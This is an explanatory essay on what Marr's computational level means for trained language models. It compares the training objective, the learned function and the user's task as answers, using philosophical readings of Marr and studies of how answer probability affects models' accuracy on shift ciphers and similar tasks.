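# The computational level of a trained neural network: training objective, learned function or task

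## What is the computational level, and why is it unclear for a trained network?

In his book *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any machine that processes information at three levels. The computational level, the most abstract, covers what the machine computes and why that computation suits its situation. The middle level covers the steps of the calculation, and the lowest covers the physical parts. Marr studied sight, but researchers now also apply his scheme to artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

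The computational level of a language model is hard to specify. Some people say it is predicting the next word of a text. Others say it is computing whatever function the model's parameters determine, and still others say it is doing the tasks people give the model, such as translating a letter or fixing a program. These answers are not equivalent, and much of what people believe about the abilities and goals of language models depends on which one they have in mind.

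### Marr's cash register

Marr explained his levels with a supermarket cash register. The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so 3 and 4 go to 7. The order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that gives zero when added to it. These properties hold whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary notation, and whatever procedure the register uses to add them.

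The rules of addition do not explain why a cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them. Marr explained this by considering what people expect of a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should leave the total spent at zero. Addition has the properties that these expectations require, so Marr concluded that it is the right operation.

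The computational level therefore contains two separate arguments, one about what the machine computes and one about why. If someone uses the same cash register to combine two successive discounts of 10 per cent, it will show 20 per cent, when the true reduction is 19 per cent. The register still computes addition, but the reason for computing it no longer applies, because successive discounts don't add.

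The middle level covers the choice of a representation and an algorithm. A register might use Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The lowest level covers the hardware, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm with quite different hardware. Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled, and he gave priority to the top one. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which make sense only after one understands aerodynamics. He had given the top level the same priority in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which had four levels because it separated mechanisms from hardware. He held there that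 the problem generally determines the nature of the computation.

A register has a designer whom one could ask about the problem. An eye has none, and for human sight Marr had to work the purpose out from evidence. He credited a lecture that the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave in 1973. Some of her patients, with damage to the left parietal lobe of the brain, could not name an object or state its use, yet could convey that they perceived its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr inferred that the main job of vision is to build a description of the shapes and positions of things. For a system without a blueprint, then, the top level is a hypothesis, and evidence can count for or against it. (Philosophers disagree about what sort of hypothesis it is: about a function, a problem or a reason.)

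### How people make and use a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It takes in a sequence of tokens, and its output layer produces probabilities for the tokens that could come next (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026).

At the start of training those probabilities are worthless. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the developers run the network over a huge body of existing text and compare its probabilities at each point with the token that in fact came next. They score it by the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the tokens that occurred:

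loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and the sum runs over all positions. With natural logarithms, a token the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.61. An automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Nobody writes a rule of French grammar or a method for long division into the network, so if the finished weights support either, it is because doing so lowered the loss.

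*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows the scale of this training, because it documents every stage in the making of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its initial training run covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. That run and two shorter stages of base training took about 47 days in total, on a cluster that grew to 1,024 processors. Commercial models use more text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens.

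Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, post-training had three steps, defined here as in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, still with the next-token loss. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule checks the model's answers and training favours those that pass. From the same base, Ettinger and colleagues also made a variant for short, direct replies and another that went straight to reinforcement learning. The three steps for Olmo 3 Think took about nine days, compared with 47 for pretraining, but the time spent is a poor guide to the effect.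 According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training.

The model's weights don't change when someone uses it. The model takes the user's request as a string of tokens and outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. A simple routine picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and feeds the longer string back into the model. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

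### Three candidates for one place

The cash register's designer alone settled everything at the computational level. The designer chose the function, knew what shops needed it for, and could have checked any output against an addition table.

The developers of a language model choose an objective, which scores outputs but does not specify what they should be. Nobody has a table of the correct next-token probabilities for English, so the network has to estimate them from a great deal of text. Training then finds a function that scores well, but nobody wrote that function down or, in most respects, knows what it is. Users later apply the model for purposes that the developers may never have thought of. Marr's questions of what the system computes and why could therefore be answered by describing the objective, the learned function or the users' purposes.

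The answers differ on what a language model computes when it decodes a shift cipher, in which each letter of a message moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used such ciphers to test language models, and one of its examples is the coded message "Fgnl urer!", made with a shift of thirteen. A model asked to decode it would be correct to reply "Stay here!"

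- On the training-objective answer, it computed how probable each token is as the next one in text like its training data, and it produced "Stay here!" because those words are the likeliest to follow such a request.
- On the learned-function answer, it computed the one mapping from token sequences to next-token probabilities that its finished weights determine, and it produced "Stay here!" because that mapping gives those tokens a high probability at that point.
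- On the task answer, it computed what the user asked for, the replacement of every letter by the one thirteen places earlier in the alphabet, and it produced "Stay here!" because that is the decoded message.

The difference between the three answers is easier to see when the reply is wrong. If the reply had been "Stop here!", it would plainly be an error on the task answer. On the learned-function answer it would not be an error, since the weights determine the probabilities and the reply came from them. On the training-objective answer, it depends on the training text. People who post a solution to a cipher mostly get it right, so a good predictor would have favoured "Stay". But if the training data were full of botched solutions, a perfect predictor would botch the message as often as they did, and that would not count as an error.

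The answers also differ in how well they cover the two parts of Marr's computational level, what is computed and why. The learned function specifies exactly what is computed, but not why. The task has an obvious "why", the user's wish to read the message, but it changes with the next request. The training objective gives a "why" that holds across all requests, since the weights have their values because those values lowered the loss. However, post-training adds its own objectives, so this simple answer fits a base model better than the assistant that most people use.

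Researchers have used the training objective, the learned function and the task as the computational level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) chooses the training objective. Because humans define it explicitly, it is one of the few things about these systems that is well understood, and researchers can reason from it towards behaviour that is not. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) gives different kinds of answer for different systems. For a program that learned to play Atari games, the computational goal is to maximise reward, which is its training objective. For the part of that program that processes images, it is a learned function, a mapping from pixels to a compact description that stays the same when objects shift position. For a tool that reads hospital records, it is the task the hospital wants done,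 which is to improve patients' outcomes by predicting when they will deteriorate. Hamrick and Mohamed expected readers to disagree with these classifications and welcomed it, because disagreement brings assumptions into the open. They applied the three answers to different systems, or to a system and its part, whereas with a language model all three are candidates for the same network.

### "It only predicts words" and "it wants to help"

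Both of these are common remarks about language models, and both take a side on the computational level without announcing it.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes what follows if everyone accepts the first remark, that a language model just predicts the next token. It becomes hard to see how such a system could pose a serious threat, or how anyone could blame it for biased outputs. If it is instead an adviser or a trip planner, people will hold it to the standards of advice and planning. The paper objects to the word "just". It points out that anyone who insists on such a reductive description should not stop at tokens, because underneath the tokens there is only linear algebra. Hardly anyone wants to say that a language model is just a number cruncher, because developers optimised the number crunching for predicting tokens. But developers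 also optimised the token predictor, in post-training, for answering questions and giving advice.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy, because its makers reworked it for play after children had started playing with it. WD-40 is a water displacer that many people use as a lubricant, but its makers never much changed it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is a lubricant. They class language models with Play-Doh. The argument seems sound for the tasks that post-training targets. It helps less with a task that no developer had in mind, such as using a cipher that a user invents on the spot, because by their test that looks like using WD-40 as a lubricant.

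McCoy and colleagues argue that a model working on a sum should be seen as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". They expect its origins in next-word prediction to show in its mistakes, as they reported for ciphers, where GPT-4 did better when the hidden message was a likely sentence. This gives the remark that a model "only" predicts words a narrower meaning than usual. It concerns which problems will be harder for the model, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any of their tasks is beyond it. Producing output one token at a time does not set such a limit either. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even very simple predictors, in which the next-token probability is a linear function of the input, can compute anything that a computer can, given the right training data. This result concerns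 what is possible in principle and does not show what any actual model has learned, but it does mean that "it predicts words" leaves almost entirely open what a system has to work out in order to predict them.

The remark that a language model "wants to help" may be mistaken, and the reason depends on what we take the computational level to be. If it is the task, helping is the user's purpose, and the remark attributes that purpose to the machine. If it is the training objective, a helpful reply from a base model is a probable continuation, and one from an assistant is the kind of reply that post-training favoured. Neither fact establishes that the finished system has helping as a goal, any more than the cash register has a goal of fair prices. If it is the learned function, we could look for such a goal in how the outputs change with the circumstances, but we would still have to decide which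 patterns count as wanting.

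## Does the computational level name a function, a problem or a reason?

Marr described his computational level briefly and spent most of his effort on particular theories of vision, so philosophers have read him in different ways. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), takes the level to specify the mathematical function a system computes. Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think it must also explain why that function suits the system's surroundings. Around 1990 the psychologist John Anderson developed rational analysis, a method that starts from a goal, an environment and some limits on computation, and derives the behaviour that would be best. The differences are easiest to see in Marr's theory of how the eye finds edges.

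### Finding edges

The input to this stage of vision is an array of light intensities, one for each point of the image on the retina. A filter blurs the array with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting of neighbouring points, which removes fine noise. It then takes the Laplacian, a second derivative, which measures how the rate of change is itself changing. With *I* for the image and *G* for the Gaussian, the output is

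∇²*G* \* *I*

where the star means applying the filter at every point of the image. The system then looks for zero-crossings, the places where this output changes sign.

Zero-crossings are useful because they mark the middle of a sharp change in intensity. Suppose the intensities along a row of points, after blurring, are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps from each point to the next are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the differences between successive steps are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign changes between 4 and −4, so the zero-crossing is at the steepest step, from 12 to 18.

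So far this is arithmetic about an image, and it doesn't mention objects. "We have no right to call these edges", Marr wrote at this point in the theory, unless we can say why. His reason was that the light reaching the eye tends to change sharply where one physical surface ends and another begins, where a surface turns, where its colouring changes or where a shadow falls. A sharp change that appears in the same place under several amounts of blurring is a better guide to these physical changes than one that appears under only one, because such coincidences usually have a physical cause.

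### The function and its surroundings

For Egan, the core of the theory is the formula. It puts the filter in a class of devices that mathematicians already understand, and the same description can apply to very different things. In one of her examples, a theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows the distance and bearing of both his ship and a buried treasure from his home port can set a course to the treasure by the same subtraction.

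She calls this kind of description "environment neutral" because the filter would still compute ∇²*G* \* *I* inside an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently. She considers the claim that it represents edges a gloss, which helps people see how the mathematics bears on sight but is not part of the theory. She imagines a visual device called Visua and an exact physical copy of it on another planet, Twin Earth, where light behaves so differently that the copy's internal states correlate with shadows instead of the boundaries of objects. Both devices help their owners to see. They compute the same functions by the same steps, even though a theorist might say that one represents edges and the other shadows.

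Shagrir and Bechtel agree that the formula is what Marr meant by the "what", but they object that Egan downplays the "why". The formula alone does not explain why a system that needs to find edges should take second derivatives rather than, say, factorise numbers. The explanation also requires the physical fact about light and surfaces. On their account, the function works because it mirrors a relation in the world. Light in the scene changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, and zero-crossings of a second derivative describe those changes. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) gives a similar case outside vision. Some cells that control eye movements integrate a signal for the eye's velocity to produce one for its position, just as the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity.

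Stereo vision strengthens their argument because the images alone do not determine the answer. The brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Four points in each image allow 16 pairings, of which only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the brain finds a matching that meets two conditions: each point pairs with at most one other, and the difference in position between paired points varies smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions pick out the right pairs because a spot on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that computing the same function would not match the points correctly in a world of spiky objects.

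Egan has a good reply to the charge of neglect, though her position has moved. In Egan (1992), *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, facts about the environment only supplement a computational theory. By 2014 she counted physical facts such as the smoothness of surfaces as part of the theory, and Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), gives them a name, the "ecological component". For edge detection, this component is the fact that sharp changes at several scales usually correspond to physical boundaries. Shagrir and Bechtel aimed their criticism at other statements of her view, and it fits these later ones poorly. What remains of the dispute is narrower. Both sides think that an explanation of sight needs the physical fact, but Egan keeps that fact out of the description that makes the filter the device it is. (Shagrir, in *On Egan’s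 Conception of Computation*, goes further and argues that outside facts help settle which function a device computes at all.)

### Is naming the task enough?

Shagrir and Bechtel also reject what they call the standard reading, on which the computational level only states the task, such as turning light intensities into a description of edges, and explanation starts at the level below. They think this reading makes the computational level trivial, because neuroscientists had recorded brain cells that respond to oriented lines long before Marr's theory and so already had a rough description of the task.

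The objection also applies to language models. "It translates letters" describes what a computational theory should explain, but is not yet such a theory. A defender of the standard reading could reply that identifying the task is sometimes the hard part. Marr's view of what vision is for came from Warrington's studies of patients, and Shagrir and Bechtel grant that specifying a task can take a long investigation. They complain that Marr didn't allow for how much the specification changes along the way. Since his death, for example, researchers have distinguished a brain pathway that identifies objects from one that locates them or guides action. But this reply works better for vision than for translation, since the user of a language model states the task in the request.

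The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver instead treat the top two levels as incomplete sketches of a mechanism. Shagrir and Bechtel answer that a mechanism is inside the system, whereas the top level relates the system to what is outside it. But they agree that once we know the function, we can rule out any mechanism that would compute a different one.

### Starting from the ideal

A rational analysis of edge detection would begin with a goal, such as finding the boundaries of objects with few misses and few false alarms, rather than with the filter. It would then add facts about how often boundaries, shadows and noise produce sharp changes in intensity in the environment. It would also assume some limits, perhaps that each cell can combine signals only from nearby points. The analyst would then work out the best method under those conditions. If that method were to find the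 zero-crossings of ∇²*G* \* *I*, the analysis would explain why the eye uses them. If some other method were better, the analysis would still describe what edge detection should achieve, and the eye's filter would count as an approximation.

On this view, the mechanism matters little. *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) quotes Anderson's claim that "All mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same".

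Bayesian models of cognition, which Love groups with Anderson's work, apply probability theory to the problems that minds face. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that these models describe the function that a system should compute and assume that the mind comes close, whereas Marr's theories describe the function that it does compute, if in idealised form. A good explanation of why a system computes a function need not show that the function is the best possible. A rule of thumb can work because it tracks a real relation between a cue and an outcome, even if a better rule exists. Anderson's defenders can reply that Marr expected computational theories to show that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense", as Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge.

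They can also point to a gap in Marr's cash-register example. Mallory (2024), in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*, notes that Marr's requirements for a fair bill do not single out addition, because other operations have the same algebraic properties. Addition on a twelve-hour clock has all of them, yet a register that used it would charge 3 dollars for two items priced at 7 and 8 dollars. Mallory refers readers to Anderson for a repair. A fuller statement of the goal would rule out clock addition, since a shop also wants the bill to cover the prices of the goods.

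Love makes a more serious objection to rational analysis, which is that when an account fails to match behaviour, the theorist can change the assumed goal or environment until it succeeds. He adds that such accounts tend to ignore the time and energy a mechanism needs, and the fact that natural selection has to work with what already exists. I think the first objection is much weaker for a pretrained network, because the developers wrote down the loss and chose the text. A theorist who takes these as the goal and the environment cannot quietly change them afterwards. The limits on computation are harder to determine, because counting a network's weights does not tell us which functions training could have found.

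### Function, objective or task

Egan's reading favours the learned function, which stays the same whatever people use the model for. But the functions in her examples have short formulas that mathematicians already understood, and nobody has such a formula for a language model. A complete list of the weights would specify the function exactly but give us none of the insight that "vector subtraction" does.

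The learned function may also include too much. Shagrir and Bechtel warn that not every regularity we can measure calls for an explanation of this kind. Scientists spent about a hundred years trying to explain the heat that animals produce. Around 1930 they recognised it as a waste product and turned instead to how cells make ATP, the molecule that stores usable energy. A language model's mapping includes both its accidental quirks and everything that makes it useful, and we cannot tell them apart from the mapping alone.

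In rational analysis, the theorist has to specify a goal before deriving anything. Taking low prediction loss as the goal leads to the training objective, while taking the user's purpose leads to the task. Shagrir and Bechtel's reading requires both the learned function and an environment that it fits, but this leaves open what a language model's environment is.

### Which environment does a language model have?

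This is rarely a problem for eyes, because they evolved in a world much like the one in which people use them. But a language model's training text can differ a good deal from its conversations with users. Suppose someone types a question into a base model. In exam papers and quizzes, one question often follows another, so the model may give a high probability to a second question. That is a reasonable prediction of text, but it doesn't help a person who wanted an answer. The weights are the same in both settings, so on Egan's reading the model computes the same function in both, like Visua and its copy. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, the function suits the training text but not the conversation.

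The best argument for choosing the training text is that it shaped the weights, so regularities in the text explain much of why a base model computes the mapping it does. The argument for choosing conversations is that Shagrir and Bechtel look for the "why" in the world where a system operates, and a deployed model operates in conversations with its users.

They also stress that people affect their own visual input, since moving the eyes or head changes the image on the retina. Something similar happens in a conversation with a language model, because the model reads its own earlier tokens and the user's next message depends on the reply. An early mistake can therefore affect everything after it. In pretraining, by contrast, the network's outputs cannot change the text that follows.

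Comparing how well the function fits each environment may not tell us which one is relevant. Egan repeats a common warning that "isomorphisms are cheap", meaning that any system shares some structure with a great many things. The training text includes plenty of people answering questions, so a network that fits the text will partly fit conversations as well. In vision, Shagrir and Bechtel avoid this difficulty by first deciding what to explain, such as how an animal finds edges. We would have to do the same for a language model. If we want to know why it assigns accurate probabilities to unseen text, the relevant environment is its training text and other text like it. If we want to know why someone gets a usable translation from it, the environment has to include that person and the request.

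Either way, researchers have to study the environment. Shagrir and Bechtel criticise Marr for relying too much on general knowledge of the physical world. They give the example of gannets, seabirds that dive for fish. Researchers found that the time left before impact can be worked out from the rate at which the view of the water expands, even though the bird is accelerating. For a language model, the equivalent work would be to measure what its training text contains and what its users ask for.

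## Is the computational level next-token prediction?

The case for next-token prediction as the computational level is that every adjustment in pretraining was made to lower the cross-entropy loss. Simple mathematics shows which predictions minimize this loss, so the training objective provides an ideal to compare a model against, as rational analysis requires. Researchers have used that ideal to predict mistakes that we would not expect from the tasks alone.

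### What the loss rewards

Suppose that in text like the training data, a certain opening continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and with "coffee" the other 30 per cent. A model has to put some probability on each. Its average loss over many occurrences is the cross-entropy between the true distribution *p* and the model's distribution *q*:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

A model that predicts 70/30 has a loss of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, when "tea" comes next and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, when "coffee" does. Weighted by how often each word occurs, its average loss is about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of only 0.11 for "tea" but 2.30 for "coffee", and its average is about 0.76. A model that predicts 50/50 averages 0.69.

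A prediction of 70/30 gives the lowest average loss. If the model puts probability *q* on "tea", its average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). The slope is zero only where 0.7/*q* equals 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is at *q* = 0.7. Matching the true distribution is also optimal for any number of possible tokens, because cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true distribution, which the model cannot change, plus a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, and predicting 90/10 adds a penalty of 0.15. A model that always put all its probability on the most likely token would therefore have a very high loss.

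The objective also covers more than single tokens. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it (*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, 2026). Lowering the next-token loss therefore raises the probability of the training texts, so "predict the next token" and "model the distribution of texts" describe the same objective.

However, nobody has the true distribution of English, so developers compute the loss on a finite collection of text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) works out what would minimise that loss. If a network could represent any function, the lowest loss would come from a lookup table that stored each context in the training data with the frequencies of the tokens that followed it. For a context that occurs only once, the table would give probability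 1 to the token that followed. The table would be no help with contexts missing from the data, so it is no use to developers, who want low loss on new text of the same sort. Achieving low loss on new text is the more sensible reading of "next-token prediction" as a computational level, even though the training program never measures it directly.

### The part that people wrote

Ku and colleagues start from the training objective because people wrote it down. They reason that the problem a system has to solve shapes its behaviour. Researchers can look for these effects even when a company keeps the weights and training data secret, as is usual with leading commercial models. The ideal solution is useful even if the network only roughly approximates it, because it shows where behaviour departs from the ideal and so needs an explanation in terms of algorithms or hardware.

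They also think next-token prediction is a richer problem than it sounds, because predicting how a report of an accident continues requires inferring something about the accident. Probability theory describes the best way to make such inferences, so Ku and colleagues compare language models with ideal Bayesian reasoners and with the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. GPT-4's stated probabilities broke rules of this kind systematically, in a pattern that resembled one psychologists had found in people.

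This second comparison doesn't fit the training objective well. People wrote most of the training text, and if their judgements are incoherent, a perfect predictor of their text would reproduce the incoherence. GPT-4's answers are errors if its task is to judge probabilities, but they might be quite good as text predictions.

### How the probability of an answer affects a cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), use the training objective to make predictions about language models. In what they call the teleological approach, they identify the problem that shaped a system and then ask where that problem would make it strong or weak. Following Anderson, they divide the problem into a goal (next-word prediction), an environment (Internet text) and the limits of the neural network. They compare the mistakes they expect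 with back pain in humans, which comes from having a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

The main prediction comes from Bayes' rule. A model that decodes a message should give the output that is most probable given the input, and

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The likelihood, *P*(input | output), is the probability of the coded message if a given sentence is the answer. The prior, *P*(output), is the probability of that sentence as text, regardless of the coded message. A shift cipher is deterministic, so the likelihood should be zero for every sentence except the right one, and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact, and if a wrong answer has a likelihood slightly above zero, a high enough prior can make it the network's output.

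One of the test messages decodes to a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 replied with the more common phrase, "were changed for security reasons". With a shift of thirteen, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's reading of the letters gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.95 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.05, but "changed" is a hundred times more probable in such a sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the relative prior gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed". The correct answer, "chanted", then has a probability of 0.95 out of 5.95, or about 16 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the priors were equal.

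The effect should fade as the model gets better at the cipher. If its reading of the letters gave a likelihood of 0.9999 for the correct answer and 0.0001 for the alternative, the correct answer would get a probability of 99 per cent even with the same priors.

McCoy and colleagues derive two further predictions. Models should do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, because they have seen fewer examples and their likelihoods will be noisier. They should also do worse on improbable inputs, but this effect should be weaker because neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

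### Results on older models

The experiments covered eleven tasks and five models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0). Most of the tasks, such as reversing a list or shifting letters, have a short, fixed procedure that works equally well on any words. McCoy and colleagues took the probable sentences from a news service. To make improbable word sequences, they had another model swap some of the words for unlikely ones, then shuffled the results. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They described each task in the prompt and did not ask for reasoning.

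GPT-4's scores show how large the differences were. The counting scores come from Ku and colleagues, and the others from the 2024 paper.

| GPT-4's task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of thirteen | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable sequence: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Swapping articles with the preceding word | Probable answer: 83% | Improbable answer: 2% |
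| Counting letters in a list | Answer is 30: 97% | Answer is 29: 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Commonest variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of thirteen | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |

Task rarity strongly affected GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 25 shifts, and the most common in a large collection of web text are one, three and thirteen. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on those three and below 3 per cent on every other shift. A person who could decode one shift would presumably know how to decode them all. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a university professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account explains this well, because a model that can extract almost no information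 from the coded text must rely mostly on its prior.

Some results were less clear. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method. It also formed acronyms about equally well whether or not the answer was a probable word. Input probability made little difference on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which can't be worked out from the question and must have appeared in the training data. McCoy and colleagues also addressed the objection that language models read tokens and may lack information about the letters in them. They gave the models a spelling test, and all of them passed comfortably.

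OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 scored much higher than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

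The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared in o1, which formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. Because scores that close to perfect can hide a difference, the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, in all four tasks that varied the answer's probability. It used far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right.

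### Newer tests

Later studies ran similar tests but did not repeat the same set, so they offer only partial evidence about newer models. The closest match is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on texts encoded with a shift cipher, 25 made of English words and 25 of nonsense words. At a shift of three, GPT-4o decoded all of the English texts and 28 per cent of the nonsense ones. At a shift of nine, it decoded 68 per cent of the English texts and 32 per cent of the nonsense ones. GPT-4o almost always wrote a correct table of the letter substitutions when asked, so its difficulty was in applying the rule.

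Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorisation, since the model may have already seen common words in coded form. Their figures partly support this, because a shift of three, the most familiar of those they tried, had no advantage when the words were nonsense. Memorisation explains less at a shift of nine, where coded English is much scarcer, and a prior in favour of real words seems a better explanation there. The nonsense words may also have split into more and stranger tokens, which would be a third reason for the gap.

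Reasoning before answering can remove the effect of plausibility in some models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. On hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude without extended thinking scored 18.0 per cent for plausible sentences and 15.6 per cent for implausible ones. With thinking, it scored 58.8 and 60.8 per cent, so plausible sentences no longer had an advantage. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more from thinking on the plausible sentences.

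Other tests check whether models still follow a familiar pattern when the question has changed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made well-known puzzles trivial, and every model, including those trained to reason, did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. *BrainBench* (2026) used questions where some physical fact makes the usual answer wrong. For example, it normally makes sense to walk to a nearby place, but you need to take the car to a car wash. The models averaged 40 per cent on questions of this kind. These results fit the teleological account, but unlike the cipher experiments, the tests did not vary the probability of the answer while holding the question fixed.

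Models also still have trouble with rare words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that models copy a sequence less accurately when its tokens are rare, though copying doesn't require knowing what they mean. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical partner. Across seven base models, average accuracy on one passive construction fell from 80.4 per cent with common words to 65.8 per cent with the rarest. On causative sentences, accuracy hardly changed, from 73.8 to 74.1 per cent. The paper attributes the drops to how rare words interact with particular constructions, and does not conclude that the models lack the grammar.

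A result on yes-or-no questions fits less well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, are still strongly biased towards one of the two answers, but some lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". If word frequencies in web text were the only cause, models trained on similar text should lean the same way, so something else in their training probably contributes.

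### What a model computes and what shaped it

There is good evidence that pretraining affects which tasks are hard for a language model. Saying that the model computes next-token prediction is a further claim, which McCoy and colleagues sometimes make, as when they conclude that language models "are statistical next-word prediction systems".

They grant that other objectives might produce the same effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how probable a sentence is, and any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it has seen often in training. A network trained to fill in missing words in the middle of sentences would also learn which sentences are likely. The cipher results are therefore evidence against the idea that GPT-4 simply followed the decoding rule, but they can't show whether the effects come from next-token prediction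 or from another way of learning from text.

People show milder versions of the same effects. They read probable sentences more easily, and in at least some cases they do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. Hardly anyone would infer from this that the computational level of the human mind is next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models are, but they did not test any people.

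A more direct experiment would train identical networks on different objectives and compare their mistakes. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) comes close, using three small networks of the same design. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from feedback to judge whether sentences were correct, and a third did both. But learning from feedback requires different training material from prediction alone, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the material. This problem would be hard to avoid in any such experiment, because a network's training targets are part of its data.

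Post-training is a further difficulty. McCoy and colleagues left it out of their analysis because pretraining takes much longer, but all five models they tested were chat models that had gone through both. They therefore used pretraining alone to explain results that both kinds of training had produced. In their paper on o1, they accept this point and say that a complete teleological analysis has to cover every kind of optimisation applied to a system, including reward-based training.

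The most serious problem is that a perfect next-token predictor would not make these mistakes. As with "Stay here!", the solutions that people post are mostly right, so the true conditional distribution puts nearly all of its probability on the correct sentence, however odd it is. A model that gives "chanted" a probability of 16 per cent when that is the correct word has done badly at prediction as well as decoding. Its loss on that word is 1.83 nats, whereas a confident correct prediction would have a loss near zero. The errors are departures from the ideal that the objective sets, so they cannot show that the model attains it.

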